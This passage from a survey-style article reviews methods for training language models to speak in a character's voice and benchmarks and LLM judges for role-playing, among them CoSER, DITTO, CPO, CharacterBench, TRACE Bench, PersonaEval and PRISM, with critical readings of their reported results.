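Their data covers 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations from 771 well-known novels and other books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the conversations and wrote up the setting, each speaker's motivation and a profile of each character. The speech always comes from the book, but Claude may have inferred some of the actions and inner thoughts from the context.

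Each training example is one conversation from one character's point of view. The model receives the scene, the profiles and everything the other characters say, and learns only from predicting that character's own messages. A bare line, such as Holmes's remark about the cigar, lacks this context. The training data also includes general instruction data to keep the models useful for other tasks.

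In the test, a model plays all the characters in a scene. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original and deducts points for flaws. The tested models are Llama 3.1 before and after this training, and GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | Average judged score | Rouge-L against the book |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 10.2 |
| CoSER-8B | 56.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.5 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-70B | 59.1 | 14.8 |
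| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 12.1 |

Overlap with the references is more informative here than on RoleBench, because the references are the author's own lines. Some of the overlap may come from memorisation, since the books are famous and half of the test scenes come from the last tenth of books whose earlier parts were in the training data. One model reproduced a well-known line of Lysa Arryn's from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, which the CoSER team counts in the model's favour. The results were similar for books outside the training data.

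The inferred thoughts account for part of the gain. Without them in either training or testing, the 70B model improved by about two points instead of nearly four, so authentic speech alone still seems to help.

The CoSER team also argues that authentic dialogue is better than synthetic dialogue, because Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a role-playing model trained on synthetic conversations, scored 54.7, below plain Llama-3.1-70B. The evidence is weak, because the gap is less than one point and Higgs started from an older version of Llama.

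A more persuasive example is Cersei Lannister, the scheming queen from the same novels, who hides her anger in several scenes. CoSER-70B kept the anger hidden, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made her openly arrogant and proud. The team chose these cases, but they show a kind of restraint that RoleLLM's judge was not instructed to value.

Novels, like film scripts, give a model little practice with an assistant's tasks. The general instruction data covers those tasks, but not in a character's voice.

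### What the model already knows

A language model learns a great deal about famous characters during pretraining. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge in DITTO, a method that needs no stronger model as a teacher.

DITTO starts with Wikipedia and Wikidata profiles of 3,902 characters. The model receives two profiles and writes questions that one character could answer and the other could not. Alice, for instance, should know about the Cheshire Cat but not about the cartoon *Family Guy*. The model then answers in character using the profile, a task that mostly requires reading comprehension. The training data replaces the profile with a brief introduction, so the model has to learn to produce the same answer from knowledge it already has.

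Lu and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-Chat. To measure identity, they had GPT-4 Turbo read a conversation and pick the character from four candidates. For the 72-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 Turbo picked correctly 54% of the time before training and 90% after. The model's knowledge score rose from 4.9 to 6.6 out of ten, still below GPT-4's 7.6. The scores before training were artificially low, however, because the team used versions of Qwen-Chat with the role-playing ability removed.

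The more useful experiment used each of the four models as a teacher to write training data for all four as students. On identity, the students always outscored their teacher's own replies, even when the teacher was weak. On knowledge, they scored below the teacher, and the smallest model gained little even from the largest one's data. Conversely, the 72B model trained on the 1.8B model's data scored about as well on knowledge as a 7B model trained on its own data.

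Lu and colleagues conclude that style is easy to learn, even from a smaller model, while knowledge depends on which model is being trained. The conclusion about knowledge fits RoleLLM's results, where training improved the style of new characters but probably taught no facts about them. The conclusion about style is less certain, because picking one of four characters is an easy test and a single mention of Baker Street would identify Holmes however he talked.

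### Learning from scores

Fine-tuning gives a model finished replies to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the ones that score highly more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *RAIDEN-R1* (2025) points out that role-playing is harder to score because any reply that fits the profile and the context could be right. It therefore rewards only what simple rules can check, such as awareness of the role. A rule can check whether Holmes names Watson as his friend, but not whether he sounds impatient.

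*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes overlap with reference replies in its reward. This overlap is also easy to compute, but using it as a reward brings RoleBench's main weakness into training, because the model gets a higher reward for using the reference's words.

Most of a voice needs a judge, and judges are inconsistent. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several replies to one prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

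$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose four replies are equally good but a judge gives them 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The last gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If the last had scored 0.99, the advantages would have been the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. An accidental difference of 0.01 therefore affects the training as much as a real difference in quality.

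Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, reduce this noise by showing the judge all the replies to a prompt together, so that it scores them relative to each other. In their test with three judges, this raised the correlation with human scores by 15 to 25%. They also penalise very long replies, because models can otherwise gain reward through length. These are the results on two Chinese role-playing benchmarks, both out of five:

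| Model and benchmark | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | CPO | DPO on group-scored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CharacterEval | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3-8B, CharacterEval | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CharacterBench | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3-8B, CharacterBench | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 | 3.54 |

CPO beats GRPO every time, but the gains are small, and the Llama model's CharacterEval score is the same as before training. Ye and colleagues included DPO to show that group scoring also helps other methods. When trained on the best and worst reply from each group, DPO beat CPO in all four rows, and it is simpler to run. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred CPO to both GRPO and fine-tuning alone, but by a smaller margin than the LLM judge did.

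GRPO treats every word fragment in a reply alike. A newer variant, from *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), reinforces role-specific fragments more when the reply is above average and penalizes them less when it is below. If "savvy" turns up equally often in Jack Sparrow's good and bad replies, the effects would roughly cancel under GRPO, but the variant makes the word more likely. That could help a model that sounds too much like an assistant, but a model that already overuses catchphrases might get worse unless the judge scores that overuse lower.

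### What each method needs

| Source of the style | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | A few authentic lines per person | The model recites them where they don't fit |
| Measured features | About 25 lines and software to parse them | Subject matter passes for style, or the sentence hardly changes |
| Dialogue from novels | Whole books and a strong model to extract scenes | Little practice with questions from outside the story |
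| The model's own knowledge | A short profile and a capable base model | Small models get the facts wrong |
| Scores | A judge and many sampled replies | The model learns the judge's taste |

The best choice depends on how much dialogue the character has. Holmes appears in four novels and 56 stories, so a developer could train a model on many of his own lines. A new video-game character may have only 25 lines, which is too few for training but enough for Zhu's measurements. With a current chat model, the sensible first step is probably to put some of the character's lines in the prompt, since this requires no training and quotations made the largest difference to StyleRPA.

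## What do later benchmarks test, and how much depends on knowing a famous character?

Later benchmarks test replies within a conversation, whereas RoleBench asks single questions. Most also score replies with a trained judge or a set of yes-or-no checks instead of word overlap. CharacterEval (Tu and colleagues, 2024) was followed by CharacterBench (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), DMT-RoleBench (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), RoleMRC (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and TRACE Bench (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

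| Benchmark | Characters | Conversation | Standard for a good reply | Scorer | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleBench | 100, mostly from films and television | One question | Replies by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Rouge-L, GPT judges | Style, accuracy, knowledge |
| CharacterEval | 77 from Chinese fiction | Scripted history, one new reply | Profile and script | Judge trained on human ratings | Conversation, consistency, appeal |
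| CharacterBench | 3,956 of many kinds | Existing history, one new reply | Usually a detail from the profile or conversation | Judge trained on human ratings | 11 qualities, from memory to morality |
| DMT-RoleBench | Six types of role | Live | Profile | Judge trained on human labels | 14 measures, round by round |
| RoleMRC | 10,200 invented | Mostly one or two turns | A rule for each item | GPT-4-turbo | Style, limits of knowledge, instructions |
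| TRACE Bench | 200 cases, 122 of them invented | Live | A checklist | The model playing the user | Checklist items, memory, language, variety, length |

### Continuing a scripted conversation

Each CharacterEval item contains a character profile and part of a conversation from a script, usually about nine turns long. The model writes the character's next line. A reward model, which is a language model trained to predict human ratings, then scores that line from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, empathy and accurate knowledge.

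Among these scores, "persona-utterance" measures whether the line sounds like the character, and "persona-behavior" covers gestures and actions, which replies usually describe in brackets. The name "persona-behavior" is a little misleading, because a bracketed sneer is mostly presentation, and a model can get it right while having the character make a decision he never would.

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, ran three general models on CharacterEval. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, scoring 3.32 for utterance and 3.79 for behavior. GPT-4o was fairly close on utterance, at 3.02, but almost a full point behind on behavior, at 2.84. Both models were over a year old by then.

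CharacterEval scores only one turn of a multi-turn conversation. Yuan and colleagues object that the earlier lines come from the script, not the model. The model therefore has several authentic samples of the character's voice to copy, and it never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Ye and colleagues supplemented CharacterEval and CharacterBench with a test of whole dialogues, in which each pair of models plays through 50 simulated 15-turn conversations. Researchers still use both older benchmarks, for example in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* in June 2026.

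### Questions aimed at one trait

Most lines in a conversation reveal little about the speaker. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user tells a character "You must have sacrificed a lot", and the character replies "Sacrifice? It's all worth it". The reply expresses an opinion, but a judge using it to rate the character's memory or knowledge would have to guess.

CharacterBench builds questions around details in a character's profile. For example, one character lives in 17th-century England, so the user asks whether the character is familiar with computers. A reply that begins "Of course, computers" loses marks for "boundary consistency", which means knowing only what the character could know. Shao and colleagues applied the same standard to their Beethoven character.

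The judge, CharacterJudge, is a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained on human scores. It receives the profile, the conversation, the reply and the detail in question. It scores the reply ten times, and the most common score becomes the final score. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.68 in Chinese, compared with 0.48 for the best general model that also received the detail. Its correlation was only 0.52 for how human the reply sounds.

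Claude 3 Opus had the highest average in December 2024, with 3.82 out of 5 in Chinese and 3.88 in English. The best of the four commercial models built for role-playing scored 3.65. Claude's weakest area was factual accuracy about the character, where it scored about 2.6 and no model scored above 3.0. The questions in this area cover 105 celebrities, and the model receives only a brief profile of each, so the rest has to come from its training.

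All the models scored above 4.5 on morality, which is a strange thing to reward in a role-playing test. One of the two morality scores measures whether the model stays moral even when the profile describes an immoral character, so a model that played Hannibal Lecter as kind to everyone would do well on it. Because the models' morality scores are so similar, they raise all the averages without changing the ranking much.

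### Conversations that respond to the model

In DMT-RoleBench, GPT-4-Turbo plays the user. It has a topic and a purpose, such as finding out whether the model knows that it is Sun Wukong, and it writes each question after reading the previous reply. A trained judge then labels every round good or bad on each measure. For most measures, the score for one conversation is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\;\prod_{j=1}^{\tau} I_j$$

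Here $T$ is the number of rounds, and $I_j$ is 1 if round $j$ is good and 0 if it is bad. The product becomes 0 at the first bad round and stays there. If Sun Wukong's first bad round is the third of five, the score is 2/5, or 0.4, however well he does afterwards. Yuan and colleagues justify this by saying that real users tend to leave after a bad reply. A single bad round out of five therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0.8 if it comes last, but to 0 if it comes first.

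The rule is more lenient for two measures, displaying knowledge of the character and taking the initiative. After one good round, every later round also counts as good, because a character who did these things constantly would be overacting.

Doubao-Pro-32K, a model from ByteDance, led on seven of the 14 measures in the 2025 paper. It scored 95.1 for "personality trait", which includes linguistic style. Its developers had trained it specifically for role-playing, and all the roles in the test were Chinese. GPT-4 lost marks for describing the role instead of playing it, in lines such as "As Sun Wukong, I am a monkey".

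A live conversation can still miss much of what makes a character distinctive. Gan and colleagues took 95 free conversations published by the AI company MiniMax and derived 1,112 requirements from the characters' profiles. Even after 102 messages, the conversations had tested only 74% of the requirements. The original judge gave one conversation a score of 99.5, although it had tested only five of the character's nine requirements and never brought up the character's Mafia secrets.

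One of TRACE Bench's invented characters is Mateo Vilar, an accounting director at the Port of Barcelona. His distant cousin Lucía wants him to release a shipment now and deal with the tax later. A model called the User Agent plays Lucía and creates situations that test a list of 33 requirements, without revealing the list. For example, she lowers her voice to see whether Mateo keeps speaking at normal volume, and she talks as if they were close to see whether he corrects her.

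The User Agent marks each item as completed or failed, or abandons it if it cannot test it naturally. It can later change a completed item to failed, but a failed item stays failed. The character consistency score is the percentage of items completed. With the same MiniMax model and profiles as before, this method tested 99.9% of the requirements within 65 messages and found 185 failures, compared with 24 in the free conversations. Seven people checked a sample of 600 items from the full benchmark, and their majority verdict matched the User Agent's on 93%.

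Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, led the August 2026 ranking with an overall score of 96.0. GPT-5.5 scored 95.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.7. Character consistency makes up only 45% of this score. Language quality, variety and length make up 50%, and memory for what the user said makes up 5%. An English reply gets full marks for length if it has between 4 and 80 words, which is reasonable for a chat product but has little to do with how well a model plays Mateo.

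The eight highest-ranked models all scored between 93.5 and 95.5 on character consistency, so their order means little. Gan and colleagues then used the recorded failures to give the User Agent better tactics. The average over 26 models fell from 85.0 to 76.5, and GLM-5 rose from joint eighth on consistency to first, with 91.1. The requirements had not changed, so high scores on the original version were partly due to the User Agent's weaker tactics.

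Checklists work best for requirements that leave clear evidence in the dialogue. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet many of them and still be flat and unconvincing. Mateo's list includes his habit of saying "el tema es que", which is easy to check, but his dry humour under pressure would be much harder to assess with a yes-or-no question.

### Following instructions in character

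RoleMRC combines role-playing with reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. GPT-4o expanded one-sentence descriptions into 10,200 profiles of invented characters, and a search program matched each profile with the most and least related passages from a large collection. For example, the character Jessica Thompson, a resilient local business owner, gets one question about resilience and another about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

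She should answer the question about resilience in her own voice. The temperature conversion counts as outside her knowledge, so she must either refuse or attempt it. This boundary is rather artificial, since a business owner can presumably convert a temperature even if doing so is unrelated to her profile.

Harder items add instructions. The reply may have to include emojis or stay within a word limit, the user may insist on an answer after a refusal, or the system may forbid an answer that the character could give. GPT-4-turbo marks each reply 1 if it follows the relevant rule and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the percentage of 1s.

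In February 2025, Lu, Li and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B had a role-style score of 97% after training on RoleMRC data with DPO, the preference method described in the previous section, compared with about 70% after fine-tuning alone. Rouge-L on the full test fell from 0.38 after fine-tuning to 0.30 after DPO, so word overlap and the LLM judge's score again moved in opposite directions.

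The same trained Llama model did not repeat its 97% result on TRACE Bench, where it came 25th out of 26, with 68.6 for character consistency. RoleMRC's training and test items come from the same process and are mostly short, whereas Lucía keeps pressing for dozens of messages. The model had learned to give one reply in a suitable style, which is much easier than staying in character under pressure.

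### Taking away the character's name

Many of these characters are famous, and RoleBench favoured famous characters with distinctive voices. A model trained on many descriptions of Sun Wukong might rely on those instead of the profile. If so, a high score would be weak evidence of how well it could play a character that a user had just invented.

Peng and Chen tested this by replacing the character's name in the prompt with the label "anonymous character" in angle brackets. If the profile says that Harry Potter's friends include Ron and Hermione, the model reads that the anonymous character's friends include Ron and Hermione. After the model has replied, the researchers put the real name back, so that the judge does not penalise the label itself. These are the averages for CharacterEval's five measures of character consistency:

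| Model | With the name | Without the name | Statistically significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | No |

They also used RoleAgentBench, which has 54 characters from English and Chinese scripts. GPT-4o-mini compared the replies in both orders, and a reply won only if it was preferred both times. Replies from models given the character's name consistently won more often than replies from models that weren't given it.

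Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from memorised characters and that anonymous tests are fairer. The CharacterEval figures support this only weakly, because just one of the three models got significantly worse, by less than a tenth of a point, and the ranking stayed the same.

Memory may still matter despite the small effect, because a model can often work out whom it is playing without being given the name. Friends called Ron and Hermione, for example, would identify Harry Potter to almost anyone. CharacterEval's prompts also include part of the original conversation. In one RoleAgentBench example, a teacher asks Draco Malfoy about a flying lesson, Potter and Gryffindor. The anonymous version of Malfoy calls Potter "mudblood-loving", using an insult from the books that is not in the question. Peng and Chen acknowledge that such clues remain. Asking each model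 to guess the character's name would have shown how often the clues were enough to identify the character.

The individual scores also suggest little loss of memory. Without the name, GPT-4o's three knowledge scores fell by only about 0.05 each, none significantly. Its persona-behavior score fell by 0.23 and its persona-utterance score by 0.09, both significantly. The model seems to have kept most of its facts but acted out the character less. In the Malfoy example, the reply with the name opens with "(Scoffs)", while the anonymous one has no stage direction.

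A famous name may well help a model speak in the right manner. But using a label in angle brackets in place of the name also makes the prompt look like an unfinished form, and that alone might produce a flatter reply. Peng and Chen could have tested this by giving the character an ordinary invented name.

The judge behind the RoleAgentBench result uses RoleLLM's two criteria, so if a character's name prompts the model to exaggerate or mention more of the plot, the reply will probably win even if it is no more faithful.

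Yuan and colleagues instead gave models the character's name but less of the profile. Doubao and ErnieBot, two Chinese models, did about equally well with a full profile, a short overview or only a name. The GPT models, GLM and Qwen2 did clearly worse with less information. The comparison is rough because the three versions did not cover exactly the same roles, but it suggests that Doubao and ErnieBot could play many of these Chinese characters from what they had learned in training.

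For a famous character, the name and the profile give the model largely the same information. Removing either one may do little harm because the model can use the other. A character new to the model is a better test because the model has only the profile to work from.

### Adding a personality type

Peng and Chen also tried to improve the anonymous performances by adding a Myers-Briggs personality type, such as INTJ, to the prompt, with an explanation of the categories. The type came from one of three sources: the model's answers, in character, to a 60-item questionnaire, an interview that another model scored, or fan votes on a website.

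GPT-4o's average score for character consistency rose from 2.80 to 2.98 with the questionnaire, 2.96 with the interview and 2.88 with the fans' votes. Gemini gained at most 0.04, and Llama's score fell slightly with all three. Peng and Chen call the improvement consistent, which overstates the results on this measure. Results on RoleAgentBench were more favourable. Two psychology students who compared Gemini's replies for five Harry Potter characters also preferred the versions with a personality type.

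GPT-4o's gain came mostly from gestures. With the questionnaire, its persona-behavior score rose from 2.54 to 3.34, while its persona-utterance score showed no significant change (2.94 to 3.02). Its scores for empathy and accurate knowledge fell a little. In the Malfoy example, the version with a personality type has him scoff again and cross his arms.

The four-letter personality type probably gave GPT-4o no new information about the character. The model had inferred the type from the profile already in its prompt, and this type helped more than the one fans had voted for. The extra text may simply have prompted the model to play the part. A control with the wrong personality type would help settle this. Adding a type is easy and worth trying when a model's performance is flat, but it is not a way to give a character a voice.

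### Characters the model has never met

El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided famous characters. Their benchmark, RPEval, has 3,061 characters created with a profile generator and GPT-4o. Volunteers chose the emotion or the yes-or-no decision that suited each character, and a scenario stayed in the benchmark only if enough of them agreed. Another 241 scenarios test whether the character reveals knowledge they should not have.

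In one of these scenarios, a Russian monk in the year 1125 is asked who directed the film *Inception*. GPT-4o's monk calls it a matter "far beyond our time" and then names Christopher Nolan. Gemini 1.5 Pro's monk stares at the questioner with a furrowed brow. GPT-4o passed 5.8% of these scenarios, compared with 59.8% for Gemini and 48.1% for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B.

No model could have memorised this monk, so fame does not explain GPT-4o's failure. It answered because it usually answers questions, and under RoleLLM's rules it would have been right to do so. The small Llama model may have done better partly because it is less able to answer. RPEval also does not test speaking style, on the grounds that judging it takes a longer exchange.

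TRACE Bench includes both kinds of character. Of its 200 cases, 78 use profiles from CharacterEval and 122 are new. 23 of the 26 models scored lower for character consistency on the new cases. Gemma 4 31B scored 97.8 on the CharacterEval cases and 94.0 on the new ones, while CoSER-70B, the model trained on dialogue from novels, scored 88.4 and 79.9.

Models' reliance on remembering famous characters could explain this result, but so could other differences between the test cases. Gan and colleagues deliberately gave the new cases more complex relationships and tasks. The new cases are also partly in English, while CharacterEval is in Chinese. To isolate the effect of fame, a benchmark would need pairs of famous and invented characters with equally detailed profiles and equally difficult scenes.

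Fictional characters are unusual in ways other than fame. Zhou and colleagues had ten people talk to ten models, for at least 20 turns per conversation, and compared the participants' ranking of the models with the rankings from three benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark put the models in the same order as the participants did.

| Benchmark | Fictional characters | Other characters |
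|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| SocialBench | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| CharacterBench | 0.83 | 0.53 |

SocialBench is a multiple-choice test of social behaviour in role-playing. All three benchmarks predicted people's preferences less well for other characters, including celebrities and everyday figures such as friends and psychologists, than for fictional ones. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance, so only CharacterBench's result for fictional characters is solid. That benchmark's creators also ran the comparison. Even so, a CharacterEval score is a poor guide for a developer who wants a model to play a convincing neighbour.

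Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaArena*, argue that famous characters are poor stand-ins for ordinary people because models have memorised them and because fiction exaggerates. They wrote profiles of 1,000 people from a public collection of blog posts, replacing names and other private details. The model being tested plays one of these people in a simulated social scene with two or three others, and three LLM judges score the result out of five.

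Models of very different abilities have fairly close averages. Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.09, GPT-4o 3.74 and DeepSeek-V3.2 3.90. Each run included only ten people. No famous characters appear in the same scenes, so the results cannot show how much fame would have helped.

A scene in PersonaArena can end once the model has shown enough of the person's background, personality, values, interests and experiences. It doesn't have to show the person's speaking style, although the blog posts are a large sample of how each person writes. If the model's prompt included a few of those posts, comparing its lines with the posts would test whether it can pick up an unfamiliar voice.

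## Can language models judge whether a voice is right?

On RoleBench, a model's overlap with the reference answer barely changed when it answered in character instead of as itself. Researchers have therefore turned to judges, since one familiar with Jack Sparrow can recognise a good line for him even if it is new.

An LLM judge needs information about the features of a character's speech, and it has to detect them in a reply and separate them from other qualities that make the reply pleasant to read. *TRACE BENCH* uses the term "criterion entanglement" for the mixing of fluency, helpfulness, length, theatricality and fidelity into one impression. RoleLLM's judge prompt introduces some of this mixing by favoring the more distinctive style.

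### Naming the speaker

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge should at least be able to tell who is talking. Each item in their benchmark gives the model a two-turn exchange and the name of the first speaker. The model has to name the second speaker, usually from four candidates with profiles. The wrong candidates have profiles similar to the right speaker's.

Most of the items, 26,208, come from the novels in the CoSER data. Another 1,658 come from CharacterEval's Chinese scripts, and 699 from videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from child to fellow expert.

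Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 68.8% correct, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 62.0%. GPT-4o, the judge in CoSER's test, got 40.9%. GPT-3.5, which judged the English replies in the first version of *RoleLLM*, got 33.4%, not far above guessing. Twenty university students averaged 90.8%.

The students answered only 50 items, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the human score more impressive, which is reasonable, but a proper comparison would need Gemini's score on the same 50. Of these items, 45 came from novels and three from Chinese scripts. On those three, the students were right 60% of the time, the same as Gemini on all the script items. Three items are too few to prove anything, but scripts are the material most like RoleBench's.

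The benchmark is also harder than ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues started with over 110,000 exchanges, then removed very short replies and every item where the model Qwen-max had more than 50% confidence in the right answer. This left 28,565 items.

This filter tends to keep faulty items. If the answer key is wrong, a capable model will put little confidence on the "right" answer, so the item stays in. If 2% of the original keys were wrong and all of those items survived, they would make up almost 8% of the benchmark. At least one faulty item did survive, an exchange from *A Storm of Swords*. The key gives the speaker as Tywin Lannister, but the paper's analysis explains why it must be his son Tyrion. The students' high score suggests that such errors are uncommon.

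Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on surface features such as speaking style, while people work out what the speaker is trying to do. In their main example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, then complains about Malfoy. Someone replies, "You're getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy, Harry." A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because the measured tone didn't suit Ron. A human reader picks Ron because Harry has just been thinking about him.

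Gemini did use the voice as evidence here, and the line is calmer than most of Ron's, but the decisive clue has nothing to do with how anyone talks. A judge with such a narrow idea of Ron would mark down a line that his own author wrote for him, which should worry benchmark designers.

Training for role-play didn't produce better judges. Two versions of ByteDance's Doubao with extra role-play training did worse than the general models they came from, and CoSER-8B couldn't follow the instructions well enough to give usable answers. Reasoning seemed to help more. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 54.0%, against 37.7% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. But general ability may matter as much as reasoning, since o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored only 41.7%, while GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, scored 58.2%.

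All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Naming a speaker also differs from rating a performance, because a judge of role-playing is told who the character is supposed to be. GPT-4o could fail to tell Ron from Hermione and still detect that a reply full of management jargon suits neither. It could also name a speaker from plot clues without recognizing the voice.

### How often do judges agree with people?

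A more direct test is to compare people's and models' judgments of the same replies. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of replies to the same conversation, and three annotators decided which was better. On role consistency, which covers persona and tone, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 67% of pairs, GPT-5 on 66%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 65% and CharacterEval's reward model on 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

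The percentages imply that this category has only about 71 pairs, which is too few to rank the three general models, and CharacterEval's reward model may be no better than chance. A reward model that Ding and colleagues trained on human rankings reached 80%, though some of that gain may come from learning the preferences of similar annotators. They also had DeepSeek-V3.1 reword the reference replies to make the sources more uniform, which may have removed some of the voice.

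Three studies from 2026 report much closer agreement. In *RoleFUZZER*, GPT-5-mini and human annotators rated replies against each principle in a role's specification. The model agreed with the humans on 76.1% of ratings, and the humans agreed with one another on 77.0%. In *From Facts to Insights*, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *EvolvingWorld*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same winner as most annotators in 90 to 100% of character comparisons, depending on the quality being judged. Some of those comparisons were between models of unequal strength, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o.

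These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence that models can judge voice. *RoleFUZZER*'s roles include a web agent, which has rules it can break but hardly any manner of speaking. In *DREAM* (2026), GPT-4o agreed most closely on contradictions in time with fans of the books, such as when a character mentions something that hasn't happened yet. Cohen's kappa for these was 0.786, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

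Correcting for chance matters because simple percentages of agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. If two raters each report a breach in 10% of replies at random, they will still agree 82% of the time, mostly because neither reports a breach.

Some validations are weaker than they look. *ArcANE* (2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.92 between judge and annotators, but the annotators saw the judge's scores before giving their own, so the check was not independent, as the paper acknowledges. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), the only human rater was one of the paper's authors, whose scores exactly matched the judge's on 64% of dialogue ratings.

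People also disagree with each other on questions of taste, so there may be no single human opinion for a judge to match. When five people rated the character lines in Zhu's study for naturalness, their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.56.

Models are worst at judging whether wording sounds like a person at all. In *Echo-N1* (2025), GPT-5 got 44% of such items right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 51%. On deliberately misleading items, they got 28% and 32%. *Echo-N1* attributes this to training that favours polite, generic assistant prose. If so, a model acting as judge may prefer the style that a character's voice is supposed to replace.

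### PRISM: three smaller questions

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the judge model narrower questions. When asked for one overall rating, models gave too high a score to replies that suited the conversation but not the character. The results also changed with the judge model, the temperature and whether the scale had five or seven points.

Their method, PRISM, covers three dimensions. *Task framing* is what the speaker is trying to do in the conversation, *interpersonal stance* is the attitude to the listener, and *linguistic style* is the wording. For each dimension, the judge model has three options: A if the reply fits the persona, B if it is unclear and C if it doesn't fit. PRISM takes the probability that the model assigns to A and averages it over the dimensions:

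$$S(c,r) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d} q_d(A \mid c, r)$$

Here $c$ is the conversation, $r$ is the reply, and $q_d(A \mid c,r)$ is A's share of the probability of the three options.

The profile of Pinocchio, one of the test characters, describes him as innocent, naive and adventurous. The user has seen a deer and some birds, but nothing as exciting as a talking cricket. In one of the wrong replies, Pinocchio says that "observing wildlife can be a serene experience". If the probability of A is 0.5 for task framing, 0.2 for stance and 0.05 for style, the score is their average, 0.25. The separate probabilities show that the wording is the worst part.

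Li and colleagues describe this as inferring the persona from the reply. That overstates the task, because the options contain the target persona and the model never has to work out that the speaker is Pinocchio.

They tested PRISM on items with one right reply and three wrong ones for a character like this. The first column below gives the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right reply scored higher, counting a tie as half. The second gives the share of items in which the right reply scored higher than all three wrong ones. The human ratings cover a sample of 50 items.

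| Judge and method | Pairs in the right order | Right reply first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, overall rating | 84.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 91.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4, overall rating | 92.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4, overall rating after considering the three dimensions | 93.6% | 73.0% |
| People, overall rating | 96.9% | 87.0% |

The second column exaggerates PRISM's advantage. Overall ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so replies often tie, and every tie for first place counts as a failure. PRISM's scores are fractions, which rarely tie. On a harder test built from personality traits, Llama's overall ratings put the right reply first only 3.9% of the time, although picking one of the three at random would succeed a third of the time. The first column is fairer, and there GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead without PRISM. PRISM is still useful for anyone who has to score thousands of replies, because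 it brings a small open model close to GPT-5.4.

For these characters, the style question alone put 91% of pairs in the right order with Llama as the judge and 92% with Mistral. Adding the other two questions, as the full method does, lowered those figures to 89% and 87%, although Li and colleagues argue that all three dimensions are necessary.

PRISM's main limitation as a test of voice is that it compares the reply with a character profile. Pinocchio's profile contains three adjectives and a sentence of background, but none of his lines, so a reply could fit all of it and still sound like any excitable child in a cartoon.

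### Counting words

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, starts from the lines themselves. Scholars mostly use it to identify a text's author. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023; revised September 2026) surveys the main methods.

The classic evidence is function words such as "the", "but" and "of", which occur in almost any text and whose frequencies vary from writer to writer. A standard measure, Burrows's Delta, compares two texts $X$ and $Y$ on $n$ frequent words:

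$$\Delta(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(X)-z_i(Y)\right|, \qquad z_i(X)=\frac{f_i(X)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $f_i(X)$ is the frequency of word $i$ in text $X$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its average and standard deviation across all texts in the collection. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ stops the most common words from dominating the result.

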